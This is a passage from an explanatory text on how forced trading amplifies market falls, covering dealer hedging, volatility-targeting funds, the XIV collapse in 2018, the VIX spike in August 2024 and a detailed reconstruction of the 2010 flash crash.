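A dealer who buys the $95 put from a client gains if the share falls and loses if it rises. To cancel that out, the dealer buys some shares. The right number depends on the option's *delta*, the change in its price for a $1 move in the share. At $100 the put gains about 25 cents for each dollar the share falls, so the dealer holds 25 shares against a contract on 100. As the share falls, the put becomes more sensitive, and the hedge has to grow:

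| Share price | Shares the dealer holds against one put |
|---|---|
| $100 | 25 |
| $95 | 48 |
| $90 | 74 |
| $85 | 91 |
| $70 | 100 |

*Gamma* is the rate at which delta changes as the share price moves. This dealer is "long gamma" and buys as the price falls and sells as it rises. If the share is at $70 on the expiry date, the dealer delivers the 100 shares to the client for $95 each. In a crash, a cash-backed wheel therefore adds buy orders to the order book through the dealer.

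Once the client's broker has bought back the put at $85, the dealer no longer needs the 91 shares and sells them into the falling market. If customers also buy puts for protection, the dealer who sells them is "short gamma" and must sell more shares the further the price falls, much as the portfolio insurance programs of 1987 did. Dealers who were steadying a market can therefore begin to amplify its fall within the same day if enough of their customers switch from selling options to buying them.

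Concern about this has centred on *same-day options*, which expire on the day they trade. Gamma near the strike is much higher when little time is left. At 28 percent volatility, a $1 move in a $100 share changes the hedge for one contract with a $100 strike by about 5 shares when the option has 30 days left, and by about 27 shares when it has one day left.

But large gamma matters only if dealers have a large net position. When one customer sells a put and another buys the same put, the dealer has nothing to hedge. Chukwuma Dim, Bjørn Eraker and Grigory Vilkov studied same-day options on the S&P 500 and found that high outstanding gamma did not make earlier volatility persist, and that bursts of option trading did not extend the index's recent moves. Jonathan Brogaard, Jaehee Han and Peter Won, however, found that more same-day trading does raise volatility. Whichever direction the effect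 runs, it is probably small on ordinary days. The data include too few severe crashes to show what dealers' hedging would do if most customers wanted to buy puts at once.

### Stop-losses, rolls and volatility targets

A client who never borrows can still set up forced trades by placing a stop-loss on shares, which becomes a market order when triggered. In the order book for ABC, a sale of 1,000 shares pushed the last price down to $58.50. This would trigger every stop-loss at $59, sending more sell orders into a book with no bids left. A stop-limit order prevents a sale below a set price, but it may leave its owner holding the shares.

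Option sellers also use stop-losses. A common rule is to buy the put back if its price doubles, here to $2.40. That happens if the share falls to about $96.50, or if it stays at $100 and implied volatility rises from 28 to 40 percent. In the second case, the program may lock in a loss and cause a dealer to sell shares even though the share price hasn't moved. In simulations with AI agents, Wang and Saxena (2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*) found that selling on falling prices deepens a crash, but that hard loss limits outside the model remove the effect.

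*Rolling* means buying back the losing put and selling one that expires later. If the share drops to $90 soon after the sale, buying back the $95 put costs $6.10, and a new 60-day put at $95 sells for about $7.15. The client takes in about another dollar, so the income seems to continue. But the price of the new put still includes the loss, and the client is now exposed for two months. The dealer hardly needs to trade, since the hedge goes from 74 shares to about 66.

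A program might instead be told to lower the strike to $90. A 60-day put at $90 brings in only about $4.10, which doesn't cover the $6.10, so some traders sell two. The client is then obligated to buy 200 shares instead of 100. The dealer needs about 95 shares to hedge the two new puts, so it buys around 20 more. This roll therefore supports the share price that day but makes the account much riskier. If a margin call later forces the client out of both puts, the dealer may have close to 200 shares to sell.

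Sizing positions by volatility can also force a program to sell after a loss. Under a *volatility target*, the program holds less when the market becomes more volatile, usually in proportion to target volatility divided by estimated volatility. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites an estimate that up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management. An account might hold $100,000 of shares and aim for 15 percent volatility, the market's current level. Its program updates the volatility estimate each day and gives the latest day a weight of 6 percent, as Kohli's simulated agents do. A one-day fall of 5 percent raises the estimate to about 24 percent, and the program cuts the holding from $95,000 to about $59,000.

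It would also sell after a 5 percent rise, because volatility counts moves in both directions, and its selling would then steady the price. How often the program updates matters just as much. A program that recalculates after the close will not trade during a flash crash but will sell the next day, while one that recalculates every minute could sell at the bottom.

### How one fall causes the next

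These forced sales lower the price, and the lower price triggers more of them. Whether the process fades out depends on the *loop gain*, the further price fall that each unit of price fall causes through forced trades. Call it g. An initial fall of x causes forced trades that lower the price by another gx. That second fall causes a third of g²x, and so on. If g is less than one, the total is

x + gx + g²x + g³x + … = x ÷ (1 − g).

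A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the initial fall, a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, so small differences matter a lot near one. At one or above, the sum has no limit, and the cascade stops only when something outside it intervenes, such as new buyers or a trading halt.

The loop gain, g, depends on how much people have to sell for each 1 percent fall and how far those sales push the price down. Suppose each 1 percent fall forces $200 million of sales, and it takes $400 million of sales to push the price down 1 percent. Then g is 0.5, and news that would lower the price 2 percent on its own leads to a 4 percent fall. If market makers cancel half their bids, it takes only $200 million of sales to push the price down 1 percent, and g rises to one even though nobody has borrowed more or changed a stop-loss. A loop gain measured on a quiet day could therefore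 be badly out of date within minutes.

Buyers reduce the gain, g. If dealers who are long gamma buy $100 million of shares for every 1 percent fall, the rest of the market has to absorb only $100 million of the forced sales, and g in the original example drops to 0.25. If the dealers become short gamma and sell $100 million instead, g rises to 0.75.

The formula assumes that each extra dollar of selling moves the price by the same amount. In many markets, impact seems to grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Kohli shows that cascades then limit themselves because the gain shrinks as selling builds up. But impact also increases with volatility, which raises the gain in turbulent markets. When Kohli simulated a market with the harsher assumption of proportional impact and gave every agent automatic risk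 controls, the estimated gain reached only 0.06. The gain in a broad stock market may be far below one most of the time, but it can be much closer to one in a small market full of forced traders.

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen explained in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009) why forced selling and thin order books often occur together. The traders who supply liquidity depend on borrowed money. A trader with $10 million of capital and a lender that requires a 20 percent margin can hold $50 million of shares. If the shares fall 4 percent, the trader loses $2 million, and the remaining $8 million supports only $40 million of shares. The position is now worth $48 million, so the trader must sell $8 million of it. The sale lowers the price and causes the next loss, a cycle Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a loss spiral.

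A margin spiral increases the forced selling. If the lender responds to the turbulence by raising the margin to 25 percent, the same $8 million of capital supports only $32 million of shares, and the trader has to sell $16 million instead of $8 million. That trader won't buy what others are selling. Each lender protects itself by demanding more margin, just as each bank in the model by Danielsson and colleagues protects itself by selling, and this raises the loop gain for everyone.

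### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

In early 2018, the market for VIX futures was small, and many of its participants were forced to trade. These contracts pay according to the level of the VIX on a later date, at $1,000 a point. Credit Suisse issued a note called XIV that paid the opposite of the daily return on a basket of these futures, so if they fell 2 percent, XIV gained 2 percent. Futures prices tended to include a premium for risk, so XIV, like an option seller, earned steady profits in calm markets. It gained 487 percent between the Brexit vote in June 2016 and 1 February 2018, when it held $1.9 billion, according to *Heightened volatility in early February 2018*, a report by Le Moign and Raillon (2018) for the French markets regulator.

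Keeping that promise required trading every day. Let A be a fund's assets, L the multiple of the daily return it promises, and r the day's return on the futures. The fund starts with a futures position worth LA. By the end of the day, the position is worth LA(1 + r). The assets have become A(1 + Lr), so to deliver the right multiple tomorrow the fund needs a position of LA(1 + Lr). It has to trade the difference:

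LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1)Ar.

For an ordinary fund, L is 1 and the answer is zero. For XIV, L was −1 and the answer is 2Ar, which means buying when futures rise. A fund that promises double the return also has to buy 2Ar. Todorov (2021) notes in *Passive funds affect prices*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), that a fund betting on higher volatility and one betting on lower volatility therefore trade in the same direction, so their trades do not offset each other.

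On Friday 2 February, strong US wage figures raised fears of higher interest rates, and the nearest VIX future rose 13 percent, from 13.8 to 15.6. Under the formula, XIV had to buy $496 million of futures, or about 31,800 contracts, which matches the calculation by Le Moign and Raillon. XIV's assets fell to about $1.65 billion.

On Monday share prices fell further and VIX futures kept rising. Anyone who knew the formula could estimate how much the funds would have to buy at the end of the day. According to the BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), other traders seem to have started bidding futures up around 15:30. That raised the amount the funds had to buy, which made it more profitable to buy ahead of them. The nearest future rose 17.5 points that day, 10 of them between 16:00 and 16:15, after the stock market had closed. The BIS counted 115,862 contracts in a single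 minute at 16:08, about a quarter of the whole market. The data Le Moign and Raillon used show much smaller peaks, but also a rush at the end.

By the close, the basket that XIV tracked had risen 96 percent. The note's formula then required a purchase of about $3.2 billion, nearly twice the assets the note had that morning. Todorov calculates that all the leveraged and inverse funds together needed to buy more than 127 percent of the market in the two nearest futures. If buying 1.33 percent of that market raised the price by 1 percent, the loop gain was already one, meaning that each price rise forced enough buying to cause another rise of the same size. In *Is the tail wagging the dog?* (2018), Bank of England economist Maizels reports contacts' estimates that the funds needed to buy 120,000 to 250,000 contracts, or 55 to 110 percent of a normal day's trading.

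XIV was at $99 a share at 16:00 and had lost most of its value by 16:15. Its terms allowed Credit Suisse to terminate it after a one-day loss of 80 percent, and the bank did. The BIS puts the fall at 84 percent, while Le Moign and Raillon put it at 94 percent over three sessions. Holders of the note could lose no more than they had invested, unlike the clients of OptionSellers.com. A rival fund, SVXY, lost about as much but survived, and investors put $300 million into it in one day that week. It later cut its multiple from −1 to −0.5, which under the formula reduces its rebalancing by more than half, from 2Ar to 0.75Ar.

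The rebalancing almost certainly amplified the rise in VIX futures. The CFA Institute summary of a study by Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen attributes the collapse to mechanical buying combined with a few funds' large share of the market. It's harder to say how much this hurt share prices. The BIS found that peaks and troughs in VIX futures preceded those in S&P 500 futures, and suggests that dealers who had sold VIX futures to the funds hedged by selling stock index futures. Maizels's contacts generally saw little spillover. Le Moign and Raillon also see little for most of the day, including during a sudden fall just after 15:00 that began in stock index futures. They make an exception for the last three minutes of VIX trading, when S&P 500 futures lost another 0.7 percent.

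That is consistent with a small, late effect on share prices. The S&P 500 had already closed 4.2 percent down, so purchases after 16:00 can't explain its fall that day, though anticipation of them may have contributed a little. Holders of XIV suffered extreme losses in their accounts, and the futures market it traded in broke down for a quarter of an hour. Most shareholders' losses that Monday were bad but not exceptional.

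The same formula applies to leveraged funds that hold shares, which trade larger sums in a larger market. Oakland (2023), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, estimated that these funds sold just over $20 billion of US shares on 13 September 2022, when the S&P 500 fell 4.3 percent. That was about 3.8 percent of the value traded in S&P 500 companies, far below the 127 percent in the previous example, but it probably deepened the fall.

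### The VIX on 5 August 2024

The VIX rose even more sharply on 5 August 2024, but this time volatility funds contributed little. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates, and on Friday 2 August a US jobs report disappointed investors. Many traders had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere, a strategy that earns small, steady profits while markets are calm. As the yen rose, they had to close these positions. On Monday Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12 percent, and the S&P 500 fell 3 percent.

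*The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) describes investors selling unrelated assets to meet margin calls, with Bitcoin down as much as 20 percent. Japan's securities clearing house raised the deposits required for bets on rising share indices by 60 to 80 percent. A trader with no spare cash would have to cut the position by more than a third to meet a 60 percent increase, on top of any sales to cover losses. This was the kind of margin spiral Brunnermeier and Pedersen described, although it stopped quickly and no authority had to step in.

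The VIX moved more alarmingly than share prices did. Before the US stock market opened, it had jumped 180 percent to almost 66, a level it had previously reached only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, traced much of the jump to the way Cboe calculates the index. The calculation uses the midpoint between the bid and the ask for a range of S&P 500 options, whether or not anybody trades at those prices. It also puts heavy weight on puts with very low strikes, which few people trade at night.

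Their example is a put with a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15 cents, so the midpoint is 10 cents. If demand rises and both quotes go up by 5 cents, the midpoint becomes 15 cents. But a market maker who fears getting more buy orders than they can handle may raise the bid to 10 cents and the ask to 30 cents. The midpoint is then 20 cents, double the original, even though no trade has occurred. On 5 August the spread on some of these puts was more than 80 percent of the midpoint, compared with about 25 percent on other days.

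Puts with strikes below the market price accounted for about 86 percent of the spike. At least part of that contribution was real, since frightened investors pay more for such puts. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Cboe admitted thin trading had played a role but considered the surge justified by fears of contagion. The VIX was up about 42 points before the open but only about 15 points by the close, when it stood at around 39. Some of that drop must reflect fading fear. But VIX futures, which were easier to trade, never rose nearly as far, so a good part of the early reading probably came from the wide quotes.

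Aquilina and colleagues suggested in August that traders rushing to buy options and VIX futures drove the VIX up. By October, Todorov and Vilkov had data on the options themselves, and found that trading volume before the market opened was not much higher than on other days. They also found that dealers were long gamma when regular trading began, so their hedging would have steadied share prices. Volatility funds were much smaller relative to the futures market than in 2018.

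A false VIX reading can still trigger trades. A program that sizes its positions in inverse proportion to the VIX would have cut them by about 64 percent at the reading of 66, and by about 40 percent at the closing level of 39. Market makers' quotes on puts that hardly anyone was trading would have caused the extra sales. By Friday's close, the S&P 500 had recovered everything it lost that Monday.

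## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market fell by 5 to 6 percent in less than five minutes and made up most of the loss within the next fifteen. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), nearly $1 trillion in value temporarily disappeared. No announcement could explain the fall or the recovery, so the explanation has to lie in how people and programs were trading.

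The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published that September. It begins with the *E-mini*, a futures contract that pays according to the level of the S&P 500 on a later date, at $50 a point. Each contract was worth about $55,000 on 6 May. Investors use E-minis to raise or cut their exposure to the whole stock market in one trade. They all trade in a single electronic order book at CME, the Chicago exchange.

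### From 2:30 to the five-second pause

Prices had been falling for hours as investors worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5 percent and the VIX had risen 22.5 percent since the open. According to the staff report, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. If price impact is inversely proportional to the value of waiting buy orders, a large sale would now push the price down about twice as far as in the early morning.

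At 2:32 Waddell & Reed, a US fund management company, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. No trader had made a larger one-day change in E-mini position that year. The algorithm that placed the orders was set to sell at 9 percent of the total market volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Although a person had chosen to hedge, the program's orders therefore behaved like forced trades.

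For the first few minutes it found buyers. Some were investors who wanted the contracts. Others were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers trade for the firm's own account within seconds or less and rarely hold much for long. A third group, arbitrageurs, bought E-minis and at the same moment sold either the shares in the S&P 500 or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the index. This earned them the small difference in price and passed the selling on to the stock market.

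At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell the contracts they had bought. They sold about 2,000 over the next few minutes, competing with the program for buyers. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3 percent by 2:44. Contracts then passed faster and faster among the same few firms, which the staff report compares to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

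By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. The program had been selling an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute. At that pace, it alone could have filled every remaining buy order in 25 seconds if all its orders had been market orders.

A CME safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It pauses the market when a chain of stop orders would carry the price beyond a set distance, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When the market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose. By about 2:55 it was back at its level from before the steep fall.

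The program kept selling as the price rose, and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, faster than it had sold the first 35,000.

### Shares at a cent

Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, repeat the example of Accenture, a consulting company, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Somebody also paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

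Accenture shares traded at a cent, although nobody had judged them to be worth so little. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved by unusual amounts, since such moves may mean that the data are wrong. While staff decided whether to switch the systems back on, the firms' bids were missing from the order books. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent the orders to the exchanges instead. The fall had also triggered many of those investors' stop-loss orders, just when there were hardly any bids.

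Some of these orders reached *stub quotes*, which were posted at prices where nobody expected to trade. Exchanges required certain market makers to post a bid and an ask at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply by bidding a cent and asking $100,000. For a few minutes, these one-cent bids were the best available for some shares.

Sales at extreme prices were rare. More than 98 percent of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The extreme losses fell on a small number of people who had placed orders without a price limit.

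Exchanges and FINRA later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Under this cut-off, investors with similar orders could have very different outcomes. Suppose ABC stood at $72 at 2:40 and one investor's stop-loss order filled at $28. The cancellation would have returned the shares. Another investor whose order filled at $35 would have had no such relief and would have lost $3,700 on 100 shares, even though the price recovered within minutes.

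Buyers could also lose money when trades were cancelled. Someone who bought ABC at $28 and sold it at $60 a minute later could have the purchase cancelled and still have to honour the sale. Traders who foresaw this had good reason not to bid for shares whose prices had collapsed, even though that was where buyers were scarcest.

### A selling rule that used volume to measure liquidity

In normal conditions, selling at 9 percent of volume should have a small effect on the price, because a busy market has many willing buyers and the program sells faster when trading is heavy and slower when it is light. Between 3 and 5 May, E-mini volume averaged 98.67 contracts a second, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). At that rate the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in two hours and twenty minutes.

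On 6 May the sell program finished in about twenty minutes. To sell 35,000 contracts before the pause while keeping to 9 percent of trading volume, it needed a market trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, nearly five times the recent average. Much of that volume came from firms that did not want to keep what they had bought. The rule could not distinguish a buyer who would hold a contract for a year from one who would sell it within two seconds. Kyle (2014) says in the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this hot-potato trading sped up the sell program and probably increased its effect on the price.

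A simple model shows how strong the feedback can be. Suppose other traders produce B contracts of volume a minute for their own reasons. Each contract the program sells changes hands another k times within the minute as short-term traders pass it on. The program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so volume settles at

V = B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)).

With B at 6,000, close to the average for that week, the results are:

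| Times each contract is resold | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,600 | 590 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 4 | 10,900 | 980 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 31,600 | 2,800 | 26 minutes |
| 10 | 600,000 | 54,000 | under 2 minutes |

Once resales slightly exceed ten, volume has no stable level, and the program keeps accelerating until it has nothing left to sell. The arithmetic is the same as for the loop gain, with volume in place of price. The model is much too simple to give an estimate, because volume also rises for other reasons when traders are frightened. But it shows that a program can follow a 9 percent limit exactly and still sell many times faster than its user intended.

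Tests on past data would probably not have exposed the flaw, because volume and liquidity rise and fall together in an ordinary month and the rule would have performed well. On 6 May, volume soared as liquidity disappeared. Like the option seller's record, the rule's performance depended on normal market conditions, although the rule contained no forecast and nobody would have called it a bet on calm markets.

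Within the previous year, Waddell & Reed had run another E-mini sell program of at least this size. It combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, and no crash followed. The size of the sale alone was evidently not enough to cause a crash, but conditions differed on the two days, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule.

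### What the high-frequency traders did

CFTC records showed its economists who was on each side of every E-mini trade. Kirilenko and colleagues used them to study more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. The accounts carried no labels, so the economists sorted them by behaviour. They first picked out *intermediaries*, which bought and sold all day but held little. An intermediary's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and its position during the day could differ only slightly from its end-of-day position. The economists identified these accounts using trading data from the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

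| Group | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades |
| Market Makers | The other intermediaries, about 189 on an average day |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Accounts that end the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15 percent of their volume |
| Small Traders | Accounts that trade fewer than 10 contracts in the day |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs |

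The High Frequency Traders accounted for about 34 percent of volume before the crash and 29 percent on the day. Since total volume more than doubled, their trading still rose by at least two-thirds, but their capacity to hold contracts did not rise with it. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, which was more than these intermediaries could absorb. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess, probably because many of them could sell shares against the futures they bought.

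To see whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated an equation for each group, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ.

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, Δyₜ is the change since the previous second, and Δpₜ is the change in price. A negative δ means the group tends to return to its usual position. The β terms show whether it buys or sells as the price moves. β₀ was negative for Market Makers, so they bought in the seconds when the price fell, as a textbook market maker should. It was positive for High Frequency Traders, so they sold in those seconds.

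During the crash, the Market Makers' coefficients changed significantly, but the High Frequency Traders' coefficients hardly changed, and a joint test gave no convincing evidence that they had.

In normal trading, the High Frequency Traders were good at taking the last bids at a price just before the price fell. They accounted for 34 percent of aggressive selling in general, meaning sales that execute at once against a waiting bid, but 55 percent of it in the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped. This does little damage in a deep market, where new bids arrive, but the same behaviour can do harm when few are arriving, because it removes the remaining bids sooner. The pattern was broadly the same on 6 May, but prices moved further after these firms sold, and the effect lasted longer.

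Kirilenko and his co-authors became more cautious about assigning blame over time. In a draft from May 2011, also called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the 2017 article, they report how the traders' holdings moved with prices but do not draw causal conclusions, because holdings and prices affect each other.

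The earlier conclusion still looks right, but it needs a qualification about how these firms made the fall worse. They bought slightly more contracts than they sold over the whole fall, and the 2,000 they sold near the end were few compared with the program's 35,000. But those 2,000 were almost twice the number that buyers were still bidding for at 2:45:28, and the firms' rapid trading with one another raised the volume that set the pace of the program's selling. If the firms had stayed out, the first few thousand contracts would have needed other buyers, and the price might have started to drop sooner.

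The records leave out orders that never traded, so they cannot show who cancelled bids. This is a serious gap because a firm could have withdrawn nearly all its bids without changing how its remaining trades moved with the price. If the withdrawal of bids did more damage than the selling, this study would largely fail to detect that damage.

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that the firms buying from Waddell & Reed generally used similar algorithms, so they all moved the market in the same direction. This fits the trading records, but it is an inference because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers don't have the specifications of the programs running that day. Different programs would also look alike if each had a low limit on its holdings and all reached their limits within the same few minutes.

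### Was the sell program too small to matter?

CME objected to the staff report's focus on one customer's order. In a statement that October, it said the order's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of volume while the program was running. It also pointed out that the program had made more than half its sales while the market was rising.

The percentages are correct, but they compare the order with the wrong thing. A contract that passes through ten firms adds ten to volume and leaves the market with the same single contract for somebody to hold. What matters is how many contracts buyers were willing to keep. By that standard the program was huge. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, roughly six times the most that all the intermediaries together held at any time in those four days. Its sales also about equalled the whole gap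 between fundamental selling and buying. Without them, and with everyone else's trades unchanged, that gap would have been close to zero. (Other people's trades would have changed, of course. Some of those buyers came in only because prices had dropped.)

CME Group had earlier used trading volume as one indicator of how liquid the E-mini was compared with SPY, in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash. CME noted that E-mini volume was close to eight times SPY's between about 2:45 and 2:50. That is correct, but the period includes the moment when the E-mini book was almost empty. The E-mini may well have been more liquid than SPY even then, but volume is poor evidence of that.

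CME's point about timing is better. The price rose when the program sold faster, which is odd if its selling had driven the price down. Buyers had probably come back. Selling 7,000 contracts a minute while buy orders are returning can move the price less than selling 2,600 a minute while they are disappearing. The program therefore cannot fully explain the crash, which also depended on buyers leaving the market.

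Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that Waddell & Reed's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately against existing bids. If so, the program only added to the queue of sell orders and did not use up any bids. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained Waddell & Reed's trading data and found that about half the sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders. The program was therefore less aggressive than one that used only market orders, but much more aggressive than Nanex claimed.

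Heavy message traffic alone does not explain the crash either. Aldrich and colleagues compared the day with 9 August 2011, another tense day and the busiest in CME's history for electronic messages about orders. Prices followed a similar path over the same hour of the afternoon, but without the sudden plunge. They conclude that the data are consistent with the staff report's explanation that a large order was executed disruptively in a fragile market. They also built a simulation in which these conditions can produce a flash crash without any news. In the simulation, the danger depends on the ratio of fast traders who are using up bids and offers to slower investors who are trading on their view of what shares are worth.

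A simulation like that can show that an explanation is sufficient, but not that it is correct. Still, the combination of thin market depth and a badly paced order accounts for more of the evidence than any other explanation, and most of the others, if true, would add to it.

### When prices in different markets came apart

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose that arbitrage between markets broke down. A seller of E-minis can normally reach far more buyers than those in the E-mini order book. If the E-mini becomes slightly cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, so SPY buyers absorb some of the selling. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in the E-mini market, and the price there has to fall further to attract them.

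Suppose selling 1,000 contracts in an isolated market lowers the price by 1 percent. If that market is closely connected to three others of equal depth, the selling spreads across all four, and the price falls by about a quarter of a percent. If the connections break, the price in the seller's own market falls by the full 1 percent, even though no buyer there has withdrawn.

The timing supports this explanation. In their summary on INSEAD Knowledge, the two researchers report that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash. The stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. If the breakdown in arbitrage were merely a result of the crash, one would expect it to appear afterwards.

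But Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence suggestive, and the order of events doesn't prove causation. Arbitrageurs and market makers may have pulled back for the same reason, such as doubts about their data, and the arbitrageurs may have reacted faster. The connections cannot have failed completely, since the E-mini and SPY fell by similar amounts and Opportunistic Traders were still buying E-minis heavily. Perhaps arbitrage worked well enough to carry the selling into the stock market, then became too unreliable to bring buyers back to the futures.

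Fragmentation also mattered in the stock market, where trading in one company's shares is split among many venues. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) measured this fragmentation and found that it helps to explain which securities had extreme price moves. ETFs that traded at stub quotes tended to be highly fragmented. Madhavan warns that reforms had not ruled out another flash crash with a different trigger.

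Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some SPY trades reached the public data feed increasingly late, starting at about the time the crash began. A trader relying on the feed would have seen old, higher prices mixed in with current ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were marked as delayed, and the recovery started almost at once. Traders may therefore have returned because they could trust the data again, and not because of CME's pause, which came only shortly before. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delays may just have been a side effect of very fast trading. Because the pause and the marking of late reports came so close together, this one episode cannot show how much a five-second pause achieves by itself.

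### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house near Heathrow Airport. US authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. They said his program had contributed to the crash by keeping large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moving them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts the alleged profits at $40 million.

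Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in 2020 a Chicago judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea established the fraud, but not its effect on the market. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* observes that proving Sarao's responsibility would mean replaying the day without the spoofing to see whether the crash still happened.

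There is some indirect evidence. According to the government's complaint, Sarao's program ran for more than two hours that day, with orders worth about $170 million to $200 million, and he switched it off at 2:40. The steepest part of the fall therefore came after he had withdrawn the fake orders. He had also used similar methods on many other days without any crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism. They confirmed that sell orders far outweighed buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market price, which matches Sarao's method. Using a sample of days, they then found that such imbalances had almost no effect on subsequent prices. Experts for the government had reported a significant effect, so the two sides disagree about the statistics as well as about what happened on 6 May.

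The paper concludes that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen such a result. Fortune (2016) overstated this finding by saying that Sarao probably "couldn't" have caused the crash. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out that some programs may have read the distant part of the order book and driven away cautious buyers because of what they found there. At most, the spoofing seems to have helped thin the market before 2:40. Other traders had plenty of reasons to be nervous that afternoon, so the spoofing's share of the blame is probably small.

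### A warning signal that also relied on volume

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that their indicator, VPIN ("volume-synchronized probability of informed trading"), had measured the market's fragility before 2:32. VPIN is based on the idea that market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and that long stretches of one-sided trading are a sign of such people. After enough losses, market makers withdraw and liquidity falls.

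To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into successive buckets that each contain the same volume, V, however long they take to fill. Then one estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers trading at the ask and how much from sellers trading at the bid. Over the last n buckets,

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) ÷ (n × V),

where B and S are the buying and selling volumes. A bucket of 50,000 contracts with 31,000 sales and 19,000 purchases contributes 12,000 ÷ 50,000, or 24 percent. Easley and colleagues found abnormally high readings in the hours before the crash.

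Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated the indicator in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) and found that it reached its record after the crash, not before. They also found that it predicted volatility poorly, and that what predictive power it had came mostly from a mechanical link to how heavy trading was. The link arises from the way VPIN separates buying from selling. The standard method splits all the volume in a short interval, such as a minute, according to how the price moved, rather than classifying each trade. In quiet trading a bucket contains many such intervals, and their imbalances partly cancel. In heavy trading one or two intervals can fill a bucket, so little cancels and VPIN rises even if buying and selling are as balanced as before.

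Easley and colleagues published a reply objecting to how their critics had calculated the measure. The criticism about trading intensity is still the more serious one for anyone who wants to use VPIN as an alarm. Volume was already public, so an indicator that rises mainly because volume rises gives traders little new information. Even a correct high reading on 6 May would be only one success. Judging an alarm also requires counting the false alarms, and 9 August 2011 may have been one of them.

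### The conditions that produced the amplification

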